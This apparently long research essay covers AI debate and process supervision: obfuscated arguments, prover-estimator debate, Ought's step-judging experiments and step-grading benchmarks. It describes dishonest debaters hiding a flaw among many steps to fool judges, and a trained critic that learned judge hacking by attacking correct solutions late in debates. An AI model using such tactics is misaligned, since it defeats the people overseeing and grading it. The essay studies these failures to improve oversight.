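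The physics arguments had no such obvious sign. A physicist may feel that an approach is needlessly messy, but that feeling comes from having solved many problems and is hard to justify to a layperson. The judge also cannot simply distrust arguments that differ from how the debater reached the answer, because an honest expert often reaches it through a shortcut and then has to construct a longer argument that the judge can follow.

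### A hundred steps, one of them wrong

Suppose a false conclusion rests on 100 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and nobody knows which. The honest debater has to challenge one step and can only guess. Even a judge who never makes a mistake about a step will find the challenged step correct in 99 debates out of 100 and rule for the dishonest side. Those rulings are wrong because one correct step doesn't show that the conclusion is true.

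Checking more steps raises a judge's confidence only slowly. Suppose the judge thinks a 100-step argument is equally likely to be flawless or to have exactly one wrong step. If the judge checks ten randomly chosen steps and all are correct, the probability that the whole argument is sound rises from 50% to only 53%. It reaches 67% after 50 correct steps and passes 90% only after about 90.

Knowing how likely each step is to be right isn't enough to judge the whole argument either. If 100 steps are each 99% likely to be right and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%. If the steps are either all right or all wrong, the chance is 99%. In the case discussed here, one step is certainly wrong, so the chance is zero. A judge who sees only a list of 99% figures can't tell these cases apart.

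In another debate, the honest side's argument has 100 correct steps, and the dishonest opponent insists that one of them is wrong but admits to not knowing which. This debate reads just like the previous one. The only difference is that a randomly chosen step is certain to be right, instead of 99% likely. A fallible judge would find even this difference hard to detect. The grader in the earlier examples, who rejects 2% of correct steps and accepts 20% of wrong ones, would reject 2.0% of the steps in the honest argument and 2.8% in the flawed one.

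So a judge who trusts long arguments whenever the checked step holds up will accept nearly all the obfuscated ones, but distrusting them would mean rejecting the honest ones too. Barnes and Christiano conclude that an argument is trustworthy only if it is short enough to search for a flaw or its conclusion would hold despite a few flaws. If at least 20 of the 100 steps had to be wrong before the conclusion failed, ten random checks would find one of them about 90% of the time.

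This is much weaker than the original hope. With debaters of realistic ability, debate can support roughly the conclusions whose full arguments the debaters could write out and check.

### Making debaters commit, or write everything out

Cross-examination came out of the same project as a remedy for ambiguity. A dishonest debater could make a vague statement early on and later give it whatever meaning suited the dispute. With AI debaters, the developer can save a copy of the system at the moment it makes a statement and let the opponent question that copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't adapt its answer. (People can't be copied, so in the human debates a teammate who had seen only the earlier part answered instead.)

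Making a debater commit to an answer can help the honest side. In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge, also a program, saw only six pixels that the debaters chose. The honest debater won 74.4% of the time when the liar could change its answer during the game, and 88.9% when the liar had to name a digit at the start. Both debaters could see the whole image, though, so the honest one had the information needed to expose the lie. Cross-examination catches a debater who gives inconsistent answers, but in an obfuscated argument the dishonest debater can answer everything consistently because neither side knows where the error is.

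*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes another remedy, which is to write out the entire argument instead of zooming in on disputed steps. One debater writes it in steps that a person can judge, the other points to a single wrong step, and the judge rules on that step. Because the whole argument is written out, an opponent with about as much computing power as the writer can go through it all and find the flaw. But the argument can become very long. If an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each takes 1,000 steps to explain to a person, the written argument has a million steps. Expanding only the disputed step would need about 2,000, but it would bring back the obfuscation problem.

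The same essay explores a way to keep the shorter version by testing whether the dishonest debater could know what it claims. In the RSA example, the honest debater multiplies two new primes and shows the result to a fresh copy of the opponent. If the copy claims to know that some interval contains no factor, the honest debater can reveal a factor there. This requires test problems that have a planted answer and that the opponent can't distinguish from real problems.

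Some problems don't allow this. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a scrambled output, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a given output. If the problem fixes the output, planting an answer is as hard as solving the problem. If the output can vary, planting is easy, because the honest debater can choose an input and compute its output.

As a commenter pointed out, the copy might also say "I don't know". That would count against the original claim only if the two problems were similarly hard, and even according to the reply, nobody has found a useful way to make this similarity precise. For now, the idea is promising and works on the factoring example, which Barnes and Christiano already thought was too easy.

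### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

The most developed response is *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the opponent, called the estimator, assigns a probability to each one and to each combination of them. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim until it reaches something a person can judge. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if she has the direction right, and loses if she has it wrong.

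In the 100-step example, the estimator can answer that exactly one step is wrong and that each step has a 1% chance of being wrong. This answer implies that the conclusion is false, and the prover gains nothing on average by challenging it. If she says that 99% is too low a chance of some step being right, she gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the step is right and loses 0.99 in the one case where it is wrong.

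But a dishonest estimator can give the same answer to an honest prover. All the prover's steps are right, so she gains only 0.01 whichever one she picks, and the estimator is barely penalised for denying a true conclusion. The guarantee therefore requires a condition called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims can shift the probability of the main claim by at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of them do, ρ is 4, so doubts of 1% about every study can change the conclusion's probability by no more than 4%. For a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, so doubts of 1% about every step can overturn the conclusion.

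If the prover has a stable argument and can answer all its subclaims correctly, she can win against any estimator. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover even when the argument is unstable, and doesn't need too much more computing power than the prover. So the protocol rejects unstable arguments whether or not they are true. Rejecting a true argument is probably safer than accepting a false one, but rejecting all unstable arguments excludes much of what process supervision is used for. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say mathematical proofs are likely to be unstable and suggest verifying them by computer in a formal language.

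Dividing the chain differently doesn't help. The estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level, so the prover has to split each claim into only a few. If she divides the 100 steps into halves, each claim that both halves are right has a ρ of 2, and it takes seven levels to reach single steps. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. Here that is 2⁷, or 128, which is no better than reading all 100 steps.

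The requirement that the prover can answer every subclaim also matters. Irving noted in a forum discussion that, without it, one could make any problem stable by rewriting it in a redundant algebraic form. This form resembles the encodings behind probabilistically checkable proofs. But a prover who knows the answer to the original problem may be unable to answer the rewritten subclaims.

The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The original definition of stability used the conditional probability of one subclaim given others, and the new one limits errors in the probability of each subclaim separately. Three researchers who joined as authors found the error and repaired the proof. The corrected theorem still shows only that a good estimator exists. The proof's procedure for constructing one needs the true answers, so nobody can run it,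 and a developer has to hope that ordinary training finds something similar.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report what they call the first attempt to train such a system end to end. They used small language models with one to eight billion parameters on questions about long reading passages, with a stronger model as the judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without a clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward stayed near zero or below. In one published transcript, the subclaims have little to do with the claim they should support, and the estimator gives probabilities near 50% at every level.

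Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and how models learn, though they say they have not refuted the framework. The structural explanation seems premature because they list small models, shallow arguments and noisy judging among their limitations, and a prover that can't write coherent subclaims would fail under almost any rules. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments, so their result mainly shows that the protocol is hard to get working at this scale.

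### Are such arguments rare?

A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggested that people may be able to build obfuscated arguments only in special circumstances. Whoever builds one has to spread the possible error over many steps, which is easy with prime factors but may often be hard elsewhere. In most subjects, a lie detailed enough to fill a hundred steps might soon contradict itself.

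The reply accepts part of this. Weaker versions are common, because someone asked for the best option may give one while suspecting that more work would find a better one. In most of those cases, the opponent can win with more time. Factoring is different because a long search may produce nothing until it finds a factor. If gaps this large occurred only in problems with a recognisable structure, judges could look for that structure, but nobody has shown that the gaps are limited to such problems.

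The physics debates are the main evidence on the other side, and they suggest that the special circumstances may not be very rare. Perhaps, though, physics questions are unusually suited to the tactic, or the debaters were unusually good at it. Barnes and Christiano also mention incorrect mathematical proofs that people believed for years, although those presumably came from honest mistakes.

Later experiments have done little to settle this. Irving said that they had been too underpowered to detect the problem, and several from 2026 seem to be as well. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, which leaves little room for an argument with dozens of dependent steps. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) found that rebuttals added nothing to a single opening critique in code, logic and mathematics,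 which suggests that the disputes did not need the repeated narrowing that obfuscated arguments exploit. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether debate gives a judge a more accurate signal on checkable problems, and leaves obfuscated arguments as a separate assumption.

Training experiments have found a different problem with opponents, which is that they may learn to invent flaws as well as find them. In *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026), one model proposed solutions to competition mathematics problems and another criticised them in front of a weaker judge. The solutions improved, but the critic learned to attack everything in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In the longer debates, the critic would agree with a solution at first and then attack it in the final message, when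 the proposer could no longer respond. The published results come from one random seed, so other runs may differ.

### When every step gets a grade

Process supervision largely avoids this problem if the grader reads every step. In the physics arguments, Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw "apart from looking over every single node", which a step-by-step grader does. They also note that a developer who can check every step can drop the debate, have both sides write out complete proofs and run a checker over them. Obfuscation mainly defeats methods that examine a small part of an argument and trust the rest, such as grading only a few steps per solution to save money.

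The lack of an opponent matters little here, because the opponent wouldn't know where the flaw was either. It matters more with ordinary mistakes, which a capable critic could point out to a tired or less knowledgeable grader.

How the developer combines the grades matters more. If the reward is the average over all steps, even a perfect grader gives the argument with one wrong step in 100 99% of the full reward, despite its false conclusion. Under the weakest-link rule, the same argument gets no reward.

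Complete grading also fails if the grader can't judge a step at all. However carefully the grader checks the single line "RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X", they can't tell whether it is true. A grader who accepts whatever they can't refute will accept both lines of the dishonest argument. The grader could instead reject any step that the solution doesn't justify, which works in this example because nobody could write out the justification. But the grader would then also reject an expert's correct judgment when it rests on long experience rather than on an argument the grader can follow. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can explain why in steps a layperson could verify.

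## Experiments with people who judged one step without the rest

Grading every step exposes a flawed argument only if the grader can judge the steps. In 2020 Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought tested whether people can do this in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. Each judge saw one step of a short argument about a film review, but not the review or the other steps.

### Arguments about film reviews

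An expert read one of Roger Ebert's reviews and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false, and a second expert chose quotes from the review to undermine the argument.

Each argument came in three versions, which Ought calls trees of depth 0, 1 and 2. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotes for and against it. At depth 2, subclaims stood between the claim and the quotes, and each judgment covered only one part of the tree. A judge might see one subclaim with its quotes and say how likely it was to be true. Another might see the main claim with all its subclaims and say how likely the main claim was to be true if the subclaims were. The depth-2 trees had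 4.2 steps on average.

The analysis covers 2,722 judgments on 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. At least four people gave a probability for each step. The researchers took a percentile of these probabilities (the 50th is the median, and the 1st is close to the lowest) and accepted the step if that value exceeded a threshold. They then applied the weakest-link rule, rejecting a claim if any of its steps failed.

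Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. The median probability they gave was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly. The table shows the results after the researchers picked the best settings for each depth. Two of the original 51 trees had too few judgments at depth 2, so the totals differ slightly. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that judges accepted.

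| What judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone (depth 0) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| The claim with quotes (depth 1) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| One step of a longer argument (depth 2) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

At depth 2, this method accepted only 4% of false claims but rejected 58% of true ones. As a training reward, it would penalise most sound arguments.

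The researchers chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. Choosing settings afterwards can make almost any judges look good. Judges who saw no evidence (depth 0) reached perfect precision because two true claims happened to score well. A rule that rejected every claim would have been right about half the time. The fitted settings produced two more correct verdicts than that rule at depth 0 and nine more at depth 2, so the depth-2 result is probably not just an effect of the fitting.

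The result depends heavily on the settings, though. At depth 2, taking the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50% lowers accuracy to 0.59, and taking the median with a threshold of 75% lowers it to 0.55, the same as for the claim alone. The best setting used the 1st percentile with a threshold of 23%, which comes close to letting one sceptical judge reject a step. This suited judges who tended to believe what they read. The average probability they gave was above 50% for most steps, even when the expert thought the claim false. But they disagreed widely about the same step, so the lowest judgment depended heavily on who saw it. It also depended on how many people saw it, which Ought did not hold constant.

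### The missing comparison

The step judgments contain some information. When each step was scored at the 25th percentile of its judgments, nine trees for false claims had a step below 25%, compared with one tree for a true claim. However, the baseline judges saw no argument, so their poor results show that people couldn't guess the answers. Almost any relevant evidence might have helped them do better.

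Depth 1 is a more useful comparison because each judge saw the whole of a short argument. The fitted settings gave 33 correct verdicts out of 51 at depth 1 and 34 out of 49 at depth 2, and Ought says its results don't show whether the two differ. Depth 2 took about 32 judgments per tree, compared with seven at depth 1. Some depth-2 judges also had more to read, with up to 400 characters of subclaims compared with 200 characters of supporting quotes at depth 1. Splitting the argument therefore took more work on these reviews without a measurable benefit.

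No group read a complete depth-2 tree and gave one verdict on it. Such a group would have had the same evidence and also seen how the parts fit together. Given the same total time, it could have shown whether judging the parts separately helps or hurts.

The experiment also had no group of ordinary judges who read the whole reviews. A review of 5,000 characters takes only a few minutes to read, so anyone checking a claim about it would read it instead of collecting 32 judgments. The reviews stood in for texts that nobody has time to read, so this isn't a fault in the design. But the experts who decided which claims were true had read the whole review, so the experiment relied on the assumption that reading the whole text gives the right answer.

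Ought lists other weaknesses. Its own staff wrote the claims, knew the purpose of the experiment and had instructions to choose claims that a depth-2 tree would support best. Some participants judged several steps of the same tree, though the researchers excluded judgments from people who said this had given them context. The experiment is good evidence that people can find some faulty steps without seeing the rest, but it is not evidence that they judge steps better than whole arguments.

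### Hidden context

The mistakes are perhaps more instructive than the averages. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, Ought counts nine false claims that the judges accepted. (The published precision and accuracy for that setting fit eight, perhaps because one tree lay almost exactly on the threshold.)

One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and mentioned "slumming brats". Both phrases fit teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties, one of them a college graduate. Many of the claims were similar, in that someone who saw only the quote would think the false claim more than 60% likely, while someone who had the whole review would think it less than 10% likely. The second expert could not easily correct this impression, because a rebuttal could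 have only 200 characters and the relevant clues were often scattered across the review.

A judge who answers 60% has made no mistake, given what is on the screen. Adding judges or asking them to take more care would not help. In the earlier arithmetic for repeated checks, this is a wrong step that every check accepts.

A different problem appeared in eight of the nine trees, where judges overlooked that part of a claim had no support. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that the reviewer discussed the politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but not that the politics were the reason for the excitement. The reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history.

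Hidden context explains only part of this error. The judge could see all the subclaims and could have noticed that none supplied the missing link. But the real reason for the excitement appeared only in the review, and the second expert had to reply in quotes, which could not show that a piece of evidence was missing. Ought suggests letting rebuttals include explanations and simplifying individual steps, whose complexity contributed to eight of the nine errors.

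Hidden context can also make judges reject true claims. For six of the twelve true claims that failed at this setting, the evidence was too ambiguous or indirect for a small tree. For example, a reviewer might never say that a film is good but describe scenes over a whole paragraph that make the reader think so. A judge who sees only two sentences from that paragraph has good reason to doubt the claim, because each sentence conveys little by itself.

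Mathematical proofs hide context in several ways:

- An unstated assumption. The line is "ab = 0, so a = 0 or b = 0". This is right for ordinary numbers. It is wrong if the proof works with remainders after division by 6, because 2 × 3 then counts as 0.
- The scope of a case. A proof deals first with x ≥ 0 and notes that |x| = x. Later, while dealing with negative x, it replaces |x| with x again. A judge who gets the earlier result without the case it belongs to will accept the replacement.
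- A side condition of a theorem. L'Hôpital's rule replaces the limit of f/g with the limit of the ratio of their derivatives. In its basic form, it applies only if f and g both tend to zero or both tend to infinity. Suppose earlier lines define f(x) = x + 1 and g(x) = x + 2. As x tends to 0, the rule gives 1, but the true limit is ½. The line that applies the rule may mention only f and g.
- A shifting definition. At first d is the number of divisors of n, and the proof correctly establishes that n is a perfect square if d is odd. Later d is one particular divisor. The line "d is odd, so n is a perfect square" now fails for n = 6 and d = 3.
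- A valid step that is irrelevant or leaves a gap. The task is to prove that n is even whenever n² is even, but the writer proves that n² is even whenever n is. Every line is valid, and together they prove the wrong statement. A proof by induction that omits the starting case leaves a similar gap. "If n = n + 1, then n + 1 = n + 2" is valid, yet no number equals its successor.

In the examples about assumptions, cases, side conditions and definitions, one line is wrong, and a judge could reject it if one more fact were stated beside it as a premise. The proof that establishes something other than what was asked has no bad line, so the weakest-link rule would accept it however good the judges were. Someone has to judge separately whether the steps together establish what the task requires. People make this judgment at the top step of a depth-2 tree, and the claim about the film banned in China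 shows that they can get it wrong.

Model graders often see more than Ought's judges did. The baseline grader in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* receives the problem and the whole solution before it gives a verdict on each step. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a grader that receives the problem and all the earlier valid steps. Both graders can notice a changed definition or a condition in the problem statement, but they have much more to read, and their verdict on a step no longer depends on that step alone.

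A grader who sees the whole solution can still miss a gap. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), model judges passed between 78% and 99% of solutions from which the researchers had deleted a required step. The judges were not necessarily wrong, because they were asked whether the answer followed, and a reader can sometimes infer the missing step from the rest. But the result suggests that a grader who reports no errors may not have checked whether the solution is complete.

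### Single sentences and whole documents in translation

Research on machine translation has compared judgments of parts and wholes, which Ought's experiment did not, although the judges assessed quality instead of validity. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), professional translators compared human and machine translations. They had no statistically significant preference when judging how well single sentences conveyed the original, but they preferred the human translations when judging whole documents.

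One reason is that some errors involve more than one sentence. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) gives the example of a news article in which the machine translated the name of a cultural festival in two ways. A judge who sees only one sentence with the name in it has little reason to object. This error closely resembles the shifting definition of d in the proof.

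These studies do not show that one verdict on a whole document is better than many verdicts on its sentences, because the document judges also had more context, and either difference could explain the result. There was also no independent fact about which translation was better, as there is about whether a proof is valid. Raters can also judge each sentence while seeing the whole document. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (2021) found that raters agreed more about documents when they rated segments in full context, but that showing the whole document could increase the time per segment by as much as 68%. If checking steps needs similar context, it will save less time than the length of a step suggests.

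### Judges who could consult the text

Ought's judges saw only the argument, but the judges in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) also had limited access to the source. Each question concerned a long passage and had two possible answers. A writer had argued for each answer with supporting quotes, and professional writers then added a counter-argument to each side. The researchers started with 32 judges and kept the better-performing half. Judges had up to five minutes for each judgment.

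The same judges worked with and without the arguments, and had the passage and the quotes either way. They chose the right answer 72.8% of the time with the first round of arguments and 74.8% without arguments. After the counter-arguments, the figures were 72.2% with arguments and 74.8% without. When the researchers changed the payments to encourage judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the judges were still right slightly less often with arguments than without. None of these differences was statistically significant.

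The debate study doesn't contradict the film-review results. Ought's judges improved from chance after they received evidence, but every judge in the debate study already had quotes and some time with the passage. Any benefit from the arguments therefore had to come on top of what judges had learned from the source directly. Both studies are consistent with people benefiting mainly from the quotes and little from explanations built on them.

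One question, about what an alien ship was mainly concerned with, shows why quotes can mislead even when a judge reads an argument for each side. Both writers quoted the same plea from the ship's machine, which warned that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged. One writer concluded that the ship was delivering the passengers to its masters, and the other that the masters were bounty hunters. The honest writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but a judge has to search the whole story to confirm that.

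More recent studies with people have given mixed results on debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested two kinds of help, opposing arguments in one study and guidance from a model on what to research in another. Neither gave people an overall advantage over simply consulting a model. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy for judges with different prior beliefs about contested factual claims, and reports that debate helped. Neither paper was designed to test whether people judge single steps better than whole arguments.

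Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, come closer to that question. Their 50 participants looked for errors in solutions that a language model had written in six formats. All the solutions had the right final answer, but the researchers had put one error into some of them. When the model simply reasoned step by step, participants reported errors in 7.7% of correct solutions and found the faulty step in 95.5% of flawed ones. When it divided the problem into subproblems first, the figures were 20.8% and 90.5%.

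So dividing the solutions into subproblems didn't make checking easier, even though many participants thought this format was best for locating errors. But the groups were small. The percentages are consistent with two false alarms in 26 correct solutions for the plain format and five in 24 for the divided one, a difference that chance could easily produce. The solutions also had only about four steps, and participants saw all the steps at once. Lim and colleagues used the same model for every format, but the prompts differed, so length and wording may also have affected the results.

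They also asked participants which step led most directly to the answer, and their answers agreed only modestly. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the scores for the six formats ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. That is a problem for any method that asks people to pick out the important steps and check only those.

### Whether hard problems divide into small ones

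Ought hoped to eventually use deeper trees to evaluate claims about entire collections of books. Critics doubt that this kind of division, often called problem factorisation, can work for most hard intellectual problems. They argue that the parts depend on each other in ways nobody foresees when dividing the work. For example, an engineer designing a laser device may find that the best solution to an optical problem is a different algorithm, or that a chip problem disappears once someone understands what the customer really needs. Ten people can build such a device because they constantly explain their parts to each other, but a hundred people who each spent a tenth of the time on an isolated part would probably fail.

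The critics accept that some problems divide well. Production lines and markets for interchangeable parts depend on this. But they argue that a general method for aligning AI would have to divide every problem it was applied to, including the subproblems, and that a single important piece nobody could divide might make the method fail.

A 2018 relay of programmers gave them some support. The 103 volunteers each worked on a mathematical coding problem for ten minutes at a time, then passed their notes and code to someone who had not seen them. Each problem would have taken one of these programmers 20 to 90 minutes alone. The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four, after 48 hours of work in total. However, only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people, most volunteers had little practice, and there was no rigorous comparison with people working alone, so the relay doesn't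 show how well an experienced team would do.

In the relay, forty-one people worked in turn on a single problem, and a one-line bug remained in the code until the end. This failure is relevant to grading because it was hard for a newcomer to understand enough of the program in ten minutes to find the bug, even though it was in plain view.

Defenders reply that human organisations are a poor guide to AI systems. Copies of one model could all have the same goal and would not compete for credit. Developers could work out a good way to divide the work once and use it in every copy, and there could be far more copies than any company has employees. The critics answer that most people in real organisations already mean well and still struggle to coordinate, and that bureaucracies don't usually improve as they grow. They think the advantage of reusing a well-tested procedure is more substantial,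 but they would want it tested with people first.

Most of this dispute is about finding solutions rather than checking them. A grader who receives a finished proof doesn't have to work out how to divide the problem, because the author has already done so. Checking a step then depends on whether the parts make sense separately. That is more likely in mathematics, where an author can write down everything a step depends on, and even the critics are more optimistic about mathematics than about problems that involve the real world. Ebert's reviews were harder to judge in parts, because a reviewer's tone is spread over the whole text and nobody can list in advance which sentences affect it.

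In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply the question to safety research at the UK's AI Security Institute. Researchers who want to know whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals can divide the question into parts, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, but experts may still disagree about that part. Splitting the question is still useful if people can judge each part correctly more easily than the main question. Bowkis and colleagues say it is an open question how far this is true of such research.

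They also describe hidden context that affects the combined verdict. Ten papers might each give evidence that a system is safe, but all rely on the same doubtful theory of how models behave. People who judge the papers separately could assess each one correctly without knowing that all ten would fail together if that theory were wrong. Anyone who treated the ten verdicts as independent would be far too confident.

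To measure whether methods of this kind help, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge easily and other people can't, and treating the experts' answers as correct. Ought's experiment had roughly this structure, with experts who had read the review and judges who had not. A new version could add a group that judges the whole argument in the same total time.

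## Benchmarks: how accurately graders mark steps and whole solutions

Ought collected about 32 human judgments for each small argument about a film. Process supervision needs far more judgments than people can supply at that rate, so the grader is usually a model. Researchers test these models on step benchmarks. To build a benchmark, they collect problems, have language models write solutions, divide the solutions into steps and ask experts to mark each step right or wrong. A grader then marks the same steps without seeing the experts' labels, and its score depends on how often it agrees with them.

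Simple agreement is misleading when most steps are right. Suppose the experts accept 90 of 100 steps. A grader that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time but never finds an error. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging two shares, the correct steps that the grader accepts and the wrong steps that it rejects. For a grader with false-alarm rate a and miss rate b, it is

((1 − a) + (1 − b)) / 2.

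The grader that accepts everything has a balanced accuracy of (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, no better than a coin toss. Some benchmarks use the harmonic mean of the same two shares, called balanced F1, which penalises graders more when the two shares are far apart. That grader's balanced F1 is 0. A grader that accepts 95% of correct steps but rejects only 25% of wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 60% and a balanced F1 of about 40%.

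### Olympiad proofs marked step by step

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, October 2025) is a benchmark of 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept 200 of them, containing 1,860 steps in total. Annotators, most of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, marked 1,080 steps right and 780 wrong.

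Each solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review. The whole project took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes a step. At that rate, producing the 800,000 step labels that Lightman and colleagues used would take more than 200,000 hours, although their problems were much easier.

The table shows results from October 2025 for GPT-5, the best of the 29 graders, and for Llama-3.3-70B, a weak one. In the scores for finding the first wrong step, a grader gets credit on a flawed solution only if it identifies that exact step.

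| Grader and task | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, each step | 94.4% | 78.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5, whole solution | 85.7% | 93.7% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5, first wrong step | 78.6% | 62.7% | 70.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, each step | 98.4% | 10.1% | 54.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, whole solution | 97.6% | 16.5% | 57.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, first wrong step | 97.6% | 1.3% | 49.4% |

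The percentages imply that 42 solutions were entirely correct and 158 were flawed. Llama found the first error in two of the 158. This is typical of the weaker graders, which accept nearly every step, according to Pandit and colleagues. As models get weaker, the share of wrong steps they catch falls towards zero, and the share of correct steps they accept rises towards 100%.

Many of the missed errors are gaps in the argument. In one solution, Gemini made a general claim but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude divided a proof into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted both steps.

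### Why whole solutions get higher scores than steps

Of the 29 graders, 28 have a higher balanced accuracy on whole solutions than on steps. This doesn't show that whole solutions are easier to judge, because no grader gave a separate verdict on a whole solution. The researchers computed that verdict from the step verdicts with the weakest-link rule, so the two scores count the same judgments in different ways.

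A flawed solution has about five wrong steps on average, and the grader needs to reject only one of them to reject the whole solution. Wrongly rejecting a correct step in a flawed solution also leads to the right verdict. In a correct solution, however, one wrongly rejected step makes the verdict wrong. As a result, GPT-5 accepts 94.4% of correct steps but only 85.7% of correct solutions.

Flawed solutions have so many wrong steps partly because the annotators had to mark every step that rests on an earlier error as wrong, even if it follows validly from the steps before it. The step score is therefore a poor measure of local checking. Suppose each flawed solution contained one new error and all its later wrong steps followed validly from it. A perfect local checker would reject 158 of the 780 wrong steps, about 20%, and get a balanced accuracy of 60% on steps. It would still judge every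 whole solution correctly and find every first error.

So the higher scores for whole solutions neither refute nor support the claim that steps are easier to judge. As in Ought's experiment, there is no comparison with a single verdict on the whole solution.

GPT-5's step verdicts also provide a test of the weakest-link formula. GPT-5 had a false-alarm rate of 5.65%, and the average solution had about nine steps. If false alarms were independent, a correct nine-step solution would pass with probability 0.9435⁹, or about 59%. But 36 of the 42 correct solutions passed, or 86%. The formula would give 86% only if correct solutions averaged fewer than three steps, which is unlikely because the researchers removed solutions that had only a few long, dense steps.

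The false alarms therefore seem to cluster in certain solutions. None of GPT-5's false alarms, about 61 in total, were in the 36 correct solutions that passed, so they were all in the flawed solutions and the other six correct ones. Some may have occurred because GPT-5 marked a flaw as starting a step or two earlier than the experts did.

This makes a large difference for longer proofs. At 5.65% per step, only 31% of correct twenty-step proofs would pass. If the 36 out of 42 came from nine-step solutions, the rate within correct solutions is about 1.7%, and 71% would pass. A developer who knew only the average rate would greatly overestimate how many correct proofs would be rejected.

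For flawed solutions, the predicted pass rate depends on how many steps are wrong. With GPT-5's miss rate of 21.3%, the formula predicts that a nine-step solution passes 13% of the time if one step is wrong and 0.03% of the time if five are. In practice, 10 of 158 flawed solutions passed, or 6.3%. Without knowing how many steps were wrong in each, we can't tell whether the misses cluster too.

### Finding the right step

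GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but the published scores imply that it correctly identified the first wrong step in only 107 of those 148. In the other 41, it was right to reject the solution but identified the wrong step. Such errors matter little when filtering out flawed solutions, but they distort the rewards given to individual steps.

The 107 come from asking GPT-5 for a verdict on every step. When asked only for the first wrong step, it found 99. Of the 23 models tested both ways, 19 had higher balanced accuracy on first errors when they gave a verdict on every step. This is some evidence for step-by-step grading, since each model saw the same text both times. But balanced F1 rose for only 12, because some weaker models accepted even more errors when they had to mark each step. Pandit and colleagues suggest that going through every step makes a model inspect each one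 more closely, which helps only if the model is good enough to judge the steps.

More thinking also helped. On the step task, the balanced F1 of the open model gpt-oss-20B rose from 59.7 with low reasoning effort to 70.9 with high effort. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort attempts didn't meaningfully improve the score. The researchers attribute this to the sequential nature of checking steps, which means several low-effort attempts can't replace one high-effort attempt. Errors shared by every attempt would also prevent voting from helping, as in the earlier calculations about correlated checks.

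They also had each of the three models that wrote the solutions grade its own, and the share of steps a model judged correctly was usually higher than the share it had written correctly. They take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving, but it is weak evidence. A model could match its solving rate without checking anything by accepting all its own steps, since it would then be right about exactly the steps it had written correctly.

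### What the labels measure, and how often they are wrong

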